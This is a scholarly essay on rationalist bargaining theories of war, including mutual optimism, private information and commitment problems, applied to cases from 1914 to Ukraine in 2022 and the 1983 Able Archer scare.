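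The Japanese army expected the war of 1904 to be an even contest, but Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It was also willing to compromise if Russia would. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

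Resolve is just as hard to communicate. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. This was true, but Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing, and the German secretary of state had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering" from St Petersburg. In Fearon's model, if B can announce anything without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B announces.

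To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing its troops or making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Because these acts are risky, they can settle a crisis by revealing who is serious, but they can also commit both sides to a fight.

### A reasonable gamble on war

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) uses a simple model to show how private information leads to war. Suppose B knows that A is either strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.45 chance. The costs are the same as before, and B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

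- A strong A accepts a share of 0.65 or more. A weak A accepts 0.35 or more.
- If B offers 0.65, A accepts in either case, and B keeps 0.35.
- If B offers 0.35, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.65. A strong A fights, and war against a strong A is worth only 1 − 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.10 to B.

If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.43 on average. That is more than the 0.35 B would get from the safe offer, so B makes the low offer, knowing it has a 40 percent chance of starting a war. B would do the same whenever it put the chance that A is strong below about 55 percent.

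B would have made the same choice even if it had reasoned perfectly from what it knew, though full knowledge of A's strength would have prevented the war. The choice would still look like a misjudgment to a historian reading B's records afterwards, because they would show a government that had hoped its rival was weak and learned otherwise on the battlefield.

This is why an adviser can correct a bias more easily than uncover private information. A biased government usually already has the evidence it needs, and an adviser can point out that the government has ignored some of that evidence or would judge the same facts differently in someone else's case. Private information is held by an adversary that wants to conceal it. An adviser can look for clues, and if they raise B's estimate of the probability that A is strong from 40 to 60 percent, B will make the generous offer and avoid the war.

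But partial information can also make war more likely. If B's estimate starts at 60 percent, B makes the generous offer and there is no war. If a partly reliable report then lowers the estimate to 50 percent, B gambles on the low offer, with an even chance of war. This can happen even when the report is honest and B interprets it correctly.

If B cannot find something out about A, outsiders usually cannot either. Erik Gartzke concludes in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if private information causes war, there are substantial limits on what scholars can know about when wars will start. An adviser to B could correctly estimate the 40 percent chance of war and still not know whether this case will end in war.

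### Can two rational governments both expect to win?

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that a seemingly rational version of Blainey's argument is incoherent. In this version, two sides fight because both are confident, and each is confident because it has good news that the other hasn't heard. Fey and Ramsay use a game of dice to explain the problem.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who has the higher number. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. The bet goes ahead only if both agree.

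1. Alice might think that she should bet on a 4, 5 or 6, because those numbers are more likely to win than to lose. Bob might think the same.
2. But if Bob bets only on a 4 or higher, Alice should not bet on a 4. The best she can do is tie.
3. Bob can work this out about Alice too, so each will now bet only on a 5 or a 6. A 5 is then a bad number to bet on, because it can only tie or lose.
4. That leaves the 6s. If both players bet only on a 6, they will always tie and lose the fee, so they don't bet at all.

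A rival's readiness to fight is evidence that it is stronger than it looked, so it should make a confident government less confident. Fey and Ramsay model a dispute in which either side can always choose a settlement instead of war. They prove that rational governments in this position will never fight merely because both are optimistic, provided they start from the same assumptions and share the knowledge that war is about to begin.

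The result also holds under some kinds of irrationality. In the model, leaders who ignore some bad news still do not fight out of mutual optimism. But the result can fail if the two sides start with different assumptions that no information accounts for, such as a belief that one's own soldiers are naturally braver than the enemy's. So some biases in the model are more dangerous than others, though all of them distort what leaders believe.

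Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption that either side can always choose a settlement, because it lets one government impose peace on another that would rather fight. They worked out that in a bargaining game with this assumption, a state happy with the status quo could respond to every threat by proposing more talks, and its unhappy rival would never get a concession or a war. They rightly call this silly. In their own model, which the example of B's gamble follows, war happens only when both sides are optimistic, meaning that B thinks A is probably weak and A knows that it is strong.

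However, "optimistic" means something different here than it did when no deal existed. The B that gambles puts A's chance of winning at 0.57 on average (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.45), and a strong A puts it at 0.75. The gap is 0.18, well below the 0.25 that would rule out a deal. Given their beliefs, both would prefer any share for A between 0.65 and 0.72 to war, but they fight because B held out for a larger share for itself.

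The definition matters because Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. In further work, they find that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about their chances. The disagreement is narrower than the exchange suggests, since both pairs of authors accept that private information can cause war and differ over whether to call the cause optimism.

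The dice argument is more useful as a test of actual leaders. If disagreements about strength came mostly from private information, rational leaders would lower their estimates of their own chances when a rival refused to back down, and some would have written this down. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing this in a crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He suggested that limits on reasoning might explain disagreements about military power better than private information does. This is one scholar's reading of the record, and leaders might not write down every doubt. But his suggestion is a notable concession, since the rationalist theory is his own. It gives some reason to look for correctable errors in estimates of who would win rather than who would fight.

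### When nobody can keep the bargain

Powell uses the case of 1939 to question whether private information is the only obstacle to peace. If it were, complete knowledge would always bring peace, and Britain would have given Hitler whatever he wanted had it known what that was. Instead, Britain became readier to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

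Long wars are also hard to explain by each side's uncertainty about the other. Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination, so it is hard to believe they are still fighting to find out.

Commitment problems can explain wars like these. Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 a year for ten years. A would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year, because B is growing stronger. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps everything the prize yields from then on. Both sides know all of these facts.

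If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year, the whole yield. Next year nine years will be left, and B could expect 0.7 × 9 − 1 = 5.3 from fighting. B will therefore demand at least 5.3 of the remaining 9, leaving A with at most 3.7. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 3.7 = 4.7 to A, which is less than 6, so A attacks.

The war gives A 6 and B 2 on average, when they could have shared 10, so both would do better if A got 7 over the ten years and B got 3. But even if A took the whole yield in the first year, it would need another 6 of the remaining 9 to reach 7. B would then keep 3 when it could get 5.3 by fighting, so it would break the agreement. A knows this, and B cannot do anything today to change what it will want next year. An honest government in B has the same problem if a later one can break the deal.

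Powell's general condition is that war follows when the coming shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, fighting would be worth 2 to B now and 5.3 next year, an increase of 3.3, while war would cost the two sides only 2 in total. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.45 instead of 0.3 and stayed there, peace could be worth slightly more than 6 to A, so A would have no reason to attack.

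As Fearon stresses, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A does not expect B to attack next year or think that B is unusually greedy, so the reassurance described in the previous section would not help. Even if B proved that its aims were ordinary, A would still attack. B could make an attack less likely by limiting its own growth in power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation in this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

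### First strikes, strategic ground and the cost of peace

A large advantage to striking first can create the same problem. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 1 and war costs A 0.10 and B 0.15. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does. A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.65 in peacetime, and B will hold back only if A gets no more than 0.60, so any division of the prize leaves at least one of them wanting to attack. These two limits are the same as in the example of mutual optimism, but here the governments agree about the odds and costs of war.

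Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been enough to cause a war by themselves. Even in 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantages of attacking, he does not find that they reasoned that one side would strike however they settled their disputes. They had been at peace with the same weapons the year before. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes every other obstacle to agreement more likely to lead to war.

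Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns might have given them up to avoid a war had they been sure he would stop there. They refused largely because they expected him to use his new position to demand more. According to Powell, conceding territory in this way is dangerous when a single piece of ground, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance of power a great deal. If every concession shifts it only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting their settlement without fighting.

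Peace can also cost more than war. Deterrence requires spending on weapons every year, but most of these models treat arming as free. Suppose two states together spend 20 percent of their resources each year on deterring each other, while a war would permanently destroy 15 percent of those resources but let the winner disarm. If both care enough about the future, at least one of them will prefer to fight. President Eisenhower considered a similar possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

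The analysis so far treats each state as one person. In the original example, if A's leader bears none of the costs of a war and gains 0.20 politically from fighting, war is worth 0.80 to the leader. B would concede at most 0.75, so A's leader would prefer war even though the people of both states would prefer a deal. Powell describes a milder version in which a governing faction fights because victory would help it stay in power. Its domestic rivals might like to buy it off, but they cannot commit to sharing power later.

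### The beliefs inside the numbers

Better judgment can prevent some wars that arise from commitment problems. It could not do so in the examples, where the numbers are facts, but in practice states act on beliefs about those numbers, which can be wrong. If A expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, but it would really fall only to 0.45 and stay there, then A launches a war that a better forecast would have prevented. Such forecasts are harder to check than estimates of today's balance of power, because nobody can yet observe future forces.

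Scholars have argued about this most directly over the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), David Lake says bargaining theory correctly identifies the commitment and private information problems between the American and Iraqi governments. But he thinks these problems cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, because they are always present in world politics. He also argues that both governments deceived themselves. Washington did not seek the best information about what the war would cost, and Saddam Hussein did not properly assess American resolve.

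Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, defend a fully rational explanation. In their model, power shifts only if a state decides to build nuclear weapons, which takes time. If its rival can see the attempt, the threat of preventive war deters it, and peace holds however large the shift would have been. War becomes possible when the attempt might go unseen. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States could not be sure of detecting an Iraqi programme in time, and that war with North Korea would have cost more and achieved less.

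If Debs and Monteiro are right, better monitoring can prevent some wars that look like pure commitment problems. But their model assumes the most important beliefs, a weakness Levy also found in Stein's games. They admit that they cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. Their model shows that a government with those beliefs could rationally have gone to war. It cannot settle whether the beliefs were reasonable, which is a question for historians.

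The table lists the causes of war discussed here. "Clearer judgment" means reasoning better from the information a government has or could obtain. It does not include the power to enforce agreements.

| Cause of war | What clearer judgment could do |
|---|---|
| Biased estimates of who would win | A great deal. Even a small correction can restore a deal, though correcting only one side may widen the gap. |
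| Private information about strength or resolve | Something. It can make better use of clues and show how risky a hard bargain is, but it cannot reveal what a rival successfully hides. |
| A shift in power that will happen anyway | Nothing directly if the forecast is right. It can correct an exaggerated forecast, or suggest ways for the rising state to limit its gains. |
| Secret arming | Something, if it improves detection. A state that expects its rival to notice has less reason to try. |
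| An advantage to striking first | Little if the advantage is real. It can correct a false belief in the advantage, or favour forces that are less useful for a surprise attack. |
| Territory that brings further power | Little. It can help to find a smaller concession that does not shift the balance much. |
| Deterrence that costs more than war | Little if the costs are real. It can correct an estimate that makes war look too cheap or peace too expensive. |
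| Leaders who gain from war while others pay | Almost nothing if it only advises the leader, who may be judging his own interests correctly. |

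## Historical cases: would better judgment have kept the peace?

Researchers can use a model to identify the errors that would lead to war, but historians need records from the time to find out which errors leaders made. Cabinet minutes, telegrams and diaries often show what a leader believed, who warned him and how he responded. They cannot show what he would have done had he believed something else. Jervis accepts that such questions are hypothetical and that nobody can answer them conclusively.

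Historians use counterfactual reasoning to assess whether better judgment would have prevented a war. They change one of a leader's beliefs, hold everything else constant, and work out what the leader would then have chosen. Sometimes they can check the guess against evidence. A leader may learn the truth while he can still turn back, and his reaction suggests what he would have done had he known earlier. Or a colleague may have held the accurate belief all along, and historians can see whether that colleague opposed the war. They also have to consider later events, since a war avoided one year might have come the next.

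Historians can easily overestimate the chance that better judgment would have kept the peace. Suppose a historian is 80 percent sure of each of four things: that an accurate estimate would have reached the leader, that he would have believed it, that he would then have held back, and that his rival would not have attacked anyway. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The historian should conclude that correcting the error would probably not have kept the peace, despite being fairly confident of each step.

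### The First World War, 1914

In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia, and Russia backed Serbia. Within six weeks Germany and Austria were at war with Russia and its partners in the Triple Entente, France and Britain.

The governments involved made many mistakes. According to Jervis, all of them expected a short war. German leaders expected Britain to stay neutral and hoped that France and even Russia would too. Most governments also seem to have expected to win, though the evidence on this conflicts. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made gloomy predictions, and a statistical study of internal memoranda found more pessimism than optimism.

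Van Evera and the political scientist Jack Snyder emphasize the mistaken military belief that attackers had the advantage. If conquest is easy, a growing neighbour is dangerous, a head start of a few days may decide the war, and a state that expects to be weaker later should fight now. Van Evera finds that the French and Russian armies saw an advantage in striking first, while the German and Austrian armies thought their chances of winning were shrinking. He suspects that armies spread such ideas among civilians because it served their interests in money, size and independence.

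These beliefs had some basis. Observers of Russia's war with Japan in 1904–05 had seen entrenched defenders with machine guns kill huge numbers of attacking infantry, but they had also seen the attackers win. Germany also had some reason to hope that Britain would stay neutral, because the British cabinet was divided until the start of August.

Germany's mistaken belief that Britain would stay neutral is unusual because German leaders discovered the error during the crisis. On 29 July, the day after Austria declared war on Serbia, Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain could not stand aside if France joined the war. That night Bethmann sent urgent telegrams asking Vienna to accept mediation. Austria did not stop, Russia ordered general mobilization the next day, and Germany went ahead with its own preparations for war. On 1 August a mistaken report reached Berlin that Britain might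 stay out if Germany left France alone. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east, but his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible. German leaders evidently cared what Britain would do, but learning the truth only made them hesitate. The news might have had more effect in early July, before they had promised to support Austria.

Some scholars doubt that better judgment would have kept the peace in 1914. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued from the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and were willing to fight a general war to do so. The American political scientist Dale Copeland thinks they wanted security. In his account, they expected Russia to overtake Germany within a few years and steered the crisis towards war while they could still win. He reads Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams as an attempt to make sure Russia got the blame.

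Copeland's explanation is a commitment problem, since Russia could not promise to stay weak. But it may still depend on the error that Van Evera and Snyder describe, because Germany could not lose its chance of a quick victory by waiting if it never had one. Jervis points out that Germany's sense that time was running out came partly from its faith in the offensive.

Jervis is divided on whether misperception caused the First World War. He suspects that errors about intentions in July 1914 were not crucial, because Germany would probably have fought even if it had known it would face the whole Entente. Britain may have misjudged German aims, but it could not safely have let Germany win another European war whatever those aims were. Even a correct view of the power of the defence might not have changed the outcome. But Jervis thinks that the three emperors would have made concessions if they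 had known they faced four years of slaughter, and that the leaders of Britain and France probably would have too. In that sense, he is willing to say that misperception caused the war.

No adviser could have given them that knowledge in July 1914, but one could have told them that a long war was fairly likely, and this might have been enough. Suppose that a government values a quick victory at 50, a long war at −200, and backing down at −30. If *q* is the chance of a long war, fighting is worth 50(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, which is better than backing down only if *q* is below 32 percent. Raising the government's estimate of *q* from 10 to 40 percent would therefore change its choice from fighting to backing down.

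Moltke does not fit this argument well. In 1905 he warned the Kaiser that a war with France would be long and exhausting. He still pressed for war in 1914 because he thought Germany's position would be worse in a few years.

### The Second World War in Europe, 1939

Jervis thinks governments misread each other's intentions even more badly before 1939 than before 1914. The British and French leaders who tried to appease Hitler misunderstood him completely. Their critics understood him better but failed to see that nothing short of war would stop him. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight for Poland, and in the spring of 1940 he expected it to make peace. People also misjudged capabilities. Few expected Germany to defeat France so quickly, almost everyone overrated bombing, and the British thought the German economy was already close to its limits.

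Many of these beliefs were defensible. In the 1930s British leaders thought that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement. Leaders rarely make such allowance for a rival's fears, and in this case it misled them. Hitler had watched Britain and France give way over the Rhineland, Austria and Czechoslovakia, so he had reason to expect them to do so again. His hope in 1940 that Britain would make peace was also less foolish than it now looks, since the British cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks while France was falling.

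But correcting these errors would not have kept the peace, because each side preferred war to the concessions the other would have required. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him years earlier, while the balance of forces favoured them. If Hitler had understood them, he might have found a way to fight on better terms, which would have been worse for everyone else.

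The historian A. J. P. Taylor is the main dissenter. He described Hitler as an opportunist whom Western leaders had misled by giving way. Jervis notes that this is almost the only view of Hitler on which firmness could have deterred him. Few historians now accept Taylor's view.

None of these errors was decisive by the definition used here, but they mattered a great deal because an early war against a weaker Germany might have been quick. Jervis warns, however, that the victors might have had trouble managing the peace, since Germans and others who had never seen what Hitler would do might have continued to think well of him.

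### Japan, 1941

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. To get it back, Japan would have had to give up its conquests in China. Four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and many Americans concluded that Japan's leaders had lost their minds.

The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees. In a passage quoted by HistoryNet, he argues that Japan's decision to go to war was rational by the usual standard, a conscious calculation based on consistent values. He says officials in Tokyo held a long and agonizing debate "between two repugnant alternatives". But this standard requires only that a choice follow from the leaders' beliefs and values, so Japan's leaders could meet it despite their mistaken hope of a limited war.

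Not everyone in Tokyo was so hopeful. According to the historian Akira Iriye in *Rationality of Pearl Harbour*, Admiral Yamamoto, who conceived the attack, saw it as a strategy for a single battle and the only way to win even an initial victory, and he did not think it would win the war. Others expected the attack to leave the Americans badly shaken. Yamamoto's case suggests that a Japanese commander could judge the odds accurately and still choose to fight, which supports Jervis's view that Japan would have attacked even without expecting to win.

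In *Japan 1941*, the historian Eri Hotta describes Japanese leaders who were eager to avoid war and stayed divided until after they had decided on it, but who were tempted by the gambler's dream of winning against impossible odds. If she is right, a blunter assessment might have changed the outcome. In October 1941 the navy minister doubted that Japan could win, but he left the decision to the prime minister instead of saying so openly. An honest statement from the navy would have strengthened the doubters, though Japan would still have been short of oil.

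American officials also made an error. According to Friar Musings' *The Blind Alley*, Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, declared before Pearl Harbor that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. He was right about the disaster, but if officials concluded that pressure on Japan was safe, they had overlooked how bad the alternative to war looked in Tokyo. If they had understood this, they might have eased the embargo for a while, since their military chiefs wanted more time to reinforce the Philippines. They are less likely to have accepted Japanese rule in China, which Jervis thinks the United States would have fought to prevent. So better judgment in Washington might have delayed the war, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

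### Korea, 1950

The Korean War involved two decisions, and the errors behind them were quite different. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Soviet records that became available in the 1990s show that the North's leader, Kim Il Sung, had asked Stalin in 1949 to approve an invasion and that Stalin had refused, partly because he feared an American response. Stalin agreed in early 1950. By then American troops had left South Korea, and Acheson, now secretary of state, had publicly described a defensive line in Asia that did not include it.

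Kim and Stalin expected the Americans to stay out, or at least to arrive too late. This was a reasonable conclusion, because American policy gave South Korea little strategic importance until the attack came. The error was probably decisive. The evidence for this is unusually good, because Stalin had already refused once to approve an invasion, when he thought American intervention was more likely. A clear American commitment to defend the South would probably have made him refuse again.

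In the autumn the Americans made a misjudgment of their own. General Douglas MacArthur's forces had driven the North Koreans back, and on 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the old border. American officials thought he was bluffing, and MacArthur's forces crossed and advanced towards China. Acheson believed, as described earlier, that China knew it had nothing to fear. He had reasoned similarly about Japan nine years before. In both cases he worked out what a sensible adversary would do if it saw the situation as he did.

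This belief was much harder to defend than Stalin's. Acheson's government had received an explicit warning, and its troops had fought Chinese soldiers weeks before MacArthur launched his final offensive in late November. Outsiders could see the danger too. Jervis notes that India clearly understood the Chinese point of view in 1950. But in 1962, when China's fears were about India and China attacked it, Indian leaders saw the attack as unprovoked and decided future cooperation was impossible.

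Whether halting the American advance would have kept China out depends on what Mao wanted. Allen Whiting's 1960 study of the Chinese decision emphasized fear for China's security, which suggests that stopping well short of the Chinese border might have worked. The historian Chen Jian, who had access to Chinese sources that Whiting lacked, argues that Mao was leaning towards intervention before the Americans came near the Yalu. In his account, Mao wanted to drive them out of Korea, partly to keep up the momentum of the revolution at home. If Chen is right, Acheson misread China, but a better reading could have kept China out only if it had led the Americans to stop at the old border between North and South Korea.

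### Iraq, 2003

Historians know more about what both sides believed in this case than in most others because American forces captured Saddam Hussein's files, including recordings of his meetings. The journalist Steve Coll sued the Defense Department for access to them and used them in his 2024 book *The Achilles Trap*. The historian Joseph Stieb reviews the book in *The Icarus Trap*, published in War on the Rocks.

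Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 but did not keep the documents that could have proved it. Saddam did not think he needed them, since he assumed the CIA knew everything. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspectors, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Baghdad made critical decisions about inspections in 1998 on the assumption that Washington knew the weapons were gone. But when the inspectors left that year, Washington lost almost all its knowledge of what was happening inside Iraq.

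Saddam also believed that the United States would not accept the casualties of a serious war and that France and Russia would protect him if necessary, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that, when questioned after his capture, he defended ambiguity about his weapons as necessary to Iraq's defence, especially against Iran. The bluff would have seemed fairly safe to him because he thought Washington already knew the truth.

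American leaders interpreted almost everything Iraq did as a sign of guilt. When Iraq revealed more about its past biological weapons in 1995, they concluded that it had more to hide. When Saddam's guards rushed to keep inspectors away from certain sites, they assumed the guards were protecting weapons, although the guards' main job was protecting Saddam. He had some reason to fear for his safety, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and its intelligence agencies were working with the inspectors.

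Jervis has written that a responsible analyst could not have concluded from the available intelligence that Iraq's weapons programmes had ceased. This defence of the belief in Iraqi weapons became weaker in early 2003, when inspectors back in Iraq found no significant programmes, even at places where the CIA had told them to look. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against drawing conclusions from this about a totalitarian state. President Bush had by then made the final decision to go to war, about a month after inspections resumed.

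Duelfer and Dyson (2011), in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict*, consider the whole US-Iraq conflict from 1990 to 2003 a classic case of misperception. They argue that it was not inevitable and that neither side would have chosen it with full information about the other. Stieb thinks misperception is only part of the explanation. He allows that perfect knowledge of Iraq's disarmament might have prevented the war. But many American leaders already wanted to remove Saddam, whether to demonstrate American power after the attacks of September 2001 or to establish a democracy in the Middle East, and they were not looking for evidence that might change their minds. American allies had also misread much of Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s, but they did not insist on the same hard line.

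Debs and Monteiro offer a rival explanation, that the Iraq War was a rational preventive war. In an exchange with David Lake, they accept that both governments misperceived things but deny that this caused the war, which they think would have happened anyway. They argue that American officials were never certain that Iraq was building a bomb, but could not rule it out and, after 2001, were no longer willing to accept that uncertainty. Debs and Monteiro cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that the United States should treat an unlikely disaster as though it were certain.

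Lake answers that nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. He also finds it hard to explain why Saddam, facing almost certain invasion, did not do more to prove his innocence. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, he partly blames the deadlock on the administration's prior belief that Saddam was uniquely evil, which meant that no promise he made could be credible to it.

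Lake's best point is that the administration judged whether a war would succeed by whether it would remove Saddam, and did not seriously consider the anarchy that might follow or the cost of governing the country. This matters even if Debs and Monteiro are right about everything else. Suppose an Iraqi bomb would do the United States 100 units of harm and war would do it 2. War is then worthwhile if the chance of a bomb is above 2 percent, so something like the one percent doctrine makes sense. If war would really do 30 units of harm, the chance has to be above 30 percent. An accurate estimate of the occupation might therefore have put Iraq in the same category as North Korea, where Debs and Monteiro themselves think an attack would have done too much harm to be worthwhile.

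Underestimating the cost of the occupation is therefore the error most likely to have been decisive. But Lake suspects that the administration deliberately avoided a realistic estimate because it would have reduced public support for the war. If he is right, giving the president a better estimate in private would have achieved little. The estimate would have had to reach Congress and the voters to make a difference.

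### Ukraine, 2022

Russian records on Ukraine are closed, so the best evidence of what Vladimir Putin expected is how his army invaded. On 24 February 2022 Russian columns drove towards Kyiv with few reserves. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, working with a Ukrainian general, later concluded that Moscow had planned to take over the country in about ten days and to be ready to annex it by August. Russia withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks.

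Russian leaders had some grounds for confidence before they invaded Ukraine in 2022. They had taken Crimea in 2014 almost without a fight, and American officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days. But the Ukrainian army had spent the next eight years fighting in the country's east and had improved a great deal. The CIA's director had also flown to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Putin how the West would react. Very few Russian officials knew a full invasion was coming, so very few could have told him the plan was bad.

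If Putin had known how strongly Ukraine would resist, he would almost certainly not have used this plan. It is much less clear what he would have done instead. He might have left Ukraine alone, attacked only in the east, or waited and brought a much larger army. As with Hitler, better information might have made Putin more dangerous.

Those who think Putin would have invaded Ukraine anyway point to his aims. In 2021 he had published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He also saw Ukraine moving closer to NATO and receiving more Western weapons and training, which gave him a reason to act before it grew stronger. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, among others, regard his decision as rational. Putin said in December 2024 that, knowing what he now knew, he would have acted earlier and prepared better.

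A leader who has lost so many soldiers is unlikely to admit regret, so this statement is weak evidence. His persistence after the first failure also does not show what he would have chosen beforehand, because by then retreating would have been far worse for him than never having attacked. He probably would not have marched on Kyiv without the error, but nobody can say with much confidence whether he would still have gone to war, because the records are not available.

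### A crisis that stayed peaceful: Able Archer, 1983

All these cases ended in war. The Soviet reaction to the NATO exercise Able Archer is the usual example of a dangerous misperception that did not. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war with the Soviet bloc. Relations were already terrible. In September the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. According to a popular account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

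*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) shows that this account rests mostly on the recollections of one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He later recalled telegrams suggesting that Moscow feared a countdown to war had begun, and he linked them to Project RYaN, a Soviet-bloc programme to detect signs of a coming nuclear attack. Its planners wanted computers to combine hundreds of indicators, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, but they did not settle the list until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about the project had still not been made.

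Miles looked instead at the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. Before the exercise, an East German military report described its script and noted that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. East Germany's best spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. According to a member of the Soviet General Staff, Soviet officers were also listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to launch. The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, had called an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters.

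Miles also reports that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told the chief of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough military superiority to win without fighting. Andropov was suspicious of American aims, but he was far from believing that an attack was coming.

There is evidence on the other side. The American general Leonard Perroots described in a memorandum how a Soviet air army went on an alert that, according to intercepted signals, included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) made the memorandum widely available. British papers from March 1984 mention an "unprecedented Soviet reaction" to the exercise, according to Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less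 frightening than many have claimed* (2017). *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published a 1990 report in which a presidential advisory board found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". More evidence may still come out, as it did in November 2025, when the National Security Archive published war scare records that the State Department had removed from its official history.

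The two bodies of evidence are largely compatible. Soviet air units could have gone on alert as a precaution while leaders in Moscow paid little attention. Miles makes a good case that the leaders did not expect an attack, though he had to rely partly on the later recollections of Soviet officials, and the KGB's archives remain closed. The alert was still dangerous because the Americans could have responded with one of their own. Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against doing so. According to the advisory board, he acted on instinct and without informed guidance.

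If Miles is right, Able Archer passed without war partly because Soviet intelligence understood the exercise, but that does not make the episode strong evidence that the superpowers could safely manage a crisis. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that NATO held such exercises every year and that the Soviets knew about this one in advance. He finds an incident that September more revealing. A Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report as a false alarm, perhaps because an attack made no political sense to him.

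The shooting of the airliner shows that even a deadly misperception need not lead to war. A senior KGB officer said privately that Soviet forces would not have fired had they known the plane was carrying passengers, so the error caused the shooting. But neither side wanted to fight over it.

The most important misperception of 1983 may have been Reagan's belief that the Soviets truly feared an American attack. Torigian, drawing on Miles's work, says this belief was part of the reason Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow. If the Soviet war scare was a myth, an error seems to have helped make Reagan more conciliatory.

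### The verdicts

The table gives the most plausible verdict on each error. "Probably" means more likely than not.

| Case and error | Reasonable at the time? | Would correcting it have kept the peace? | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914: Germany hoped Britain would stay neutral | Partly | Probably not | Yes, especially if the correction had come in early July |
| 1914: governments expected a short war | Partly, though some soldiers had warned of a long one | Probably | Yes. Fischer and Copeland think Germany had strong reasons to fight |
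| 1939: Hitler and the Western powers misread each other | Often | No. War would have come earlier or on different terms | Little. Taylor is the main dissenter |
| 1941: Japan expected a limited war | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes. Hotta describes a more open choice than Sagan and Jervis do |
| June 1950: Stalin and Kim expected the United States to stay out | Yes | Probably | Less than most |
| Autumn 1950: the United States thought China had no reason to feel threatened | No | Possibly, by preventing Chinese intervention | Yes. It depends on Mao's aims |
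| 2003: the United States believed Iraq had banned weapons | At first, but less so by early 2003 | Possibly | Yes, strongly |
| 2003: the United States underrated the cost of occupying Iraq | No | Probably, if Congress and the public had seen a realistic estimate | Yes |
| 2022: Russia expected Ukraine to collapse quickly | Partly | It would have prevented the march on Kyiv, but perhaps not a war | Yes, and the Russian records are closed |
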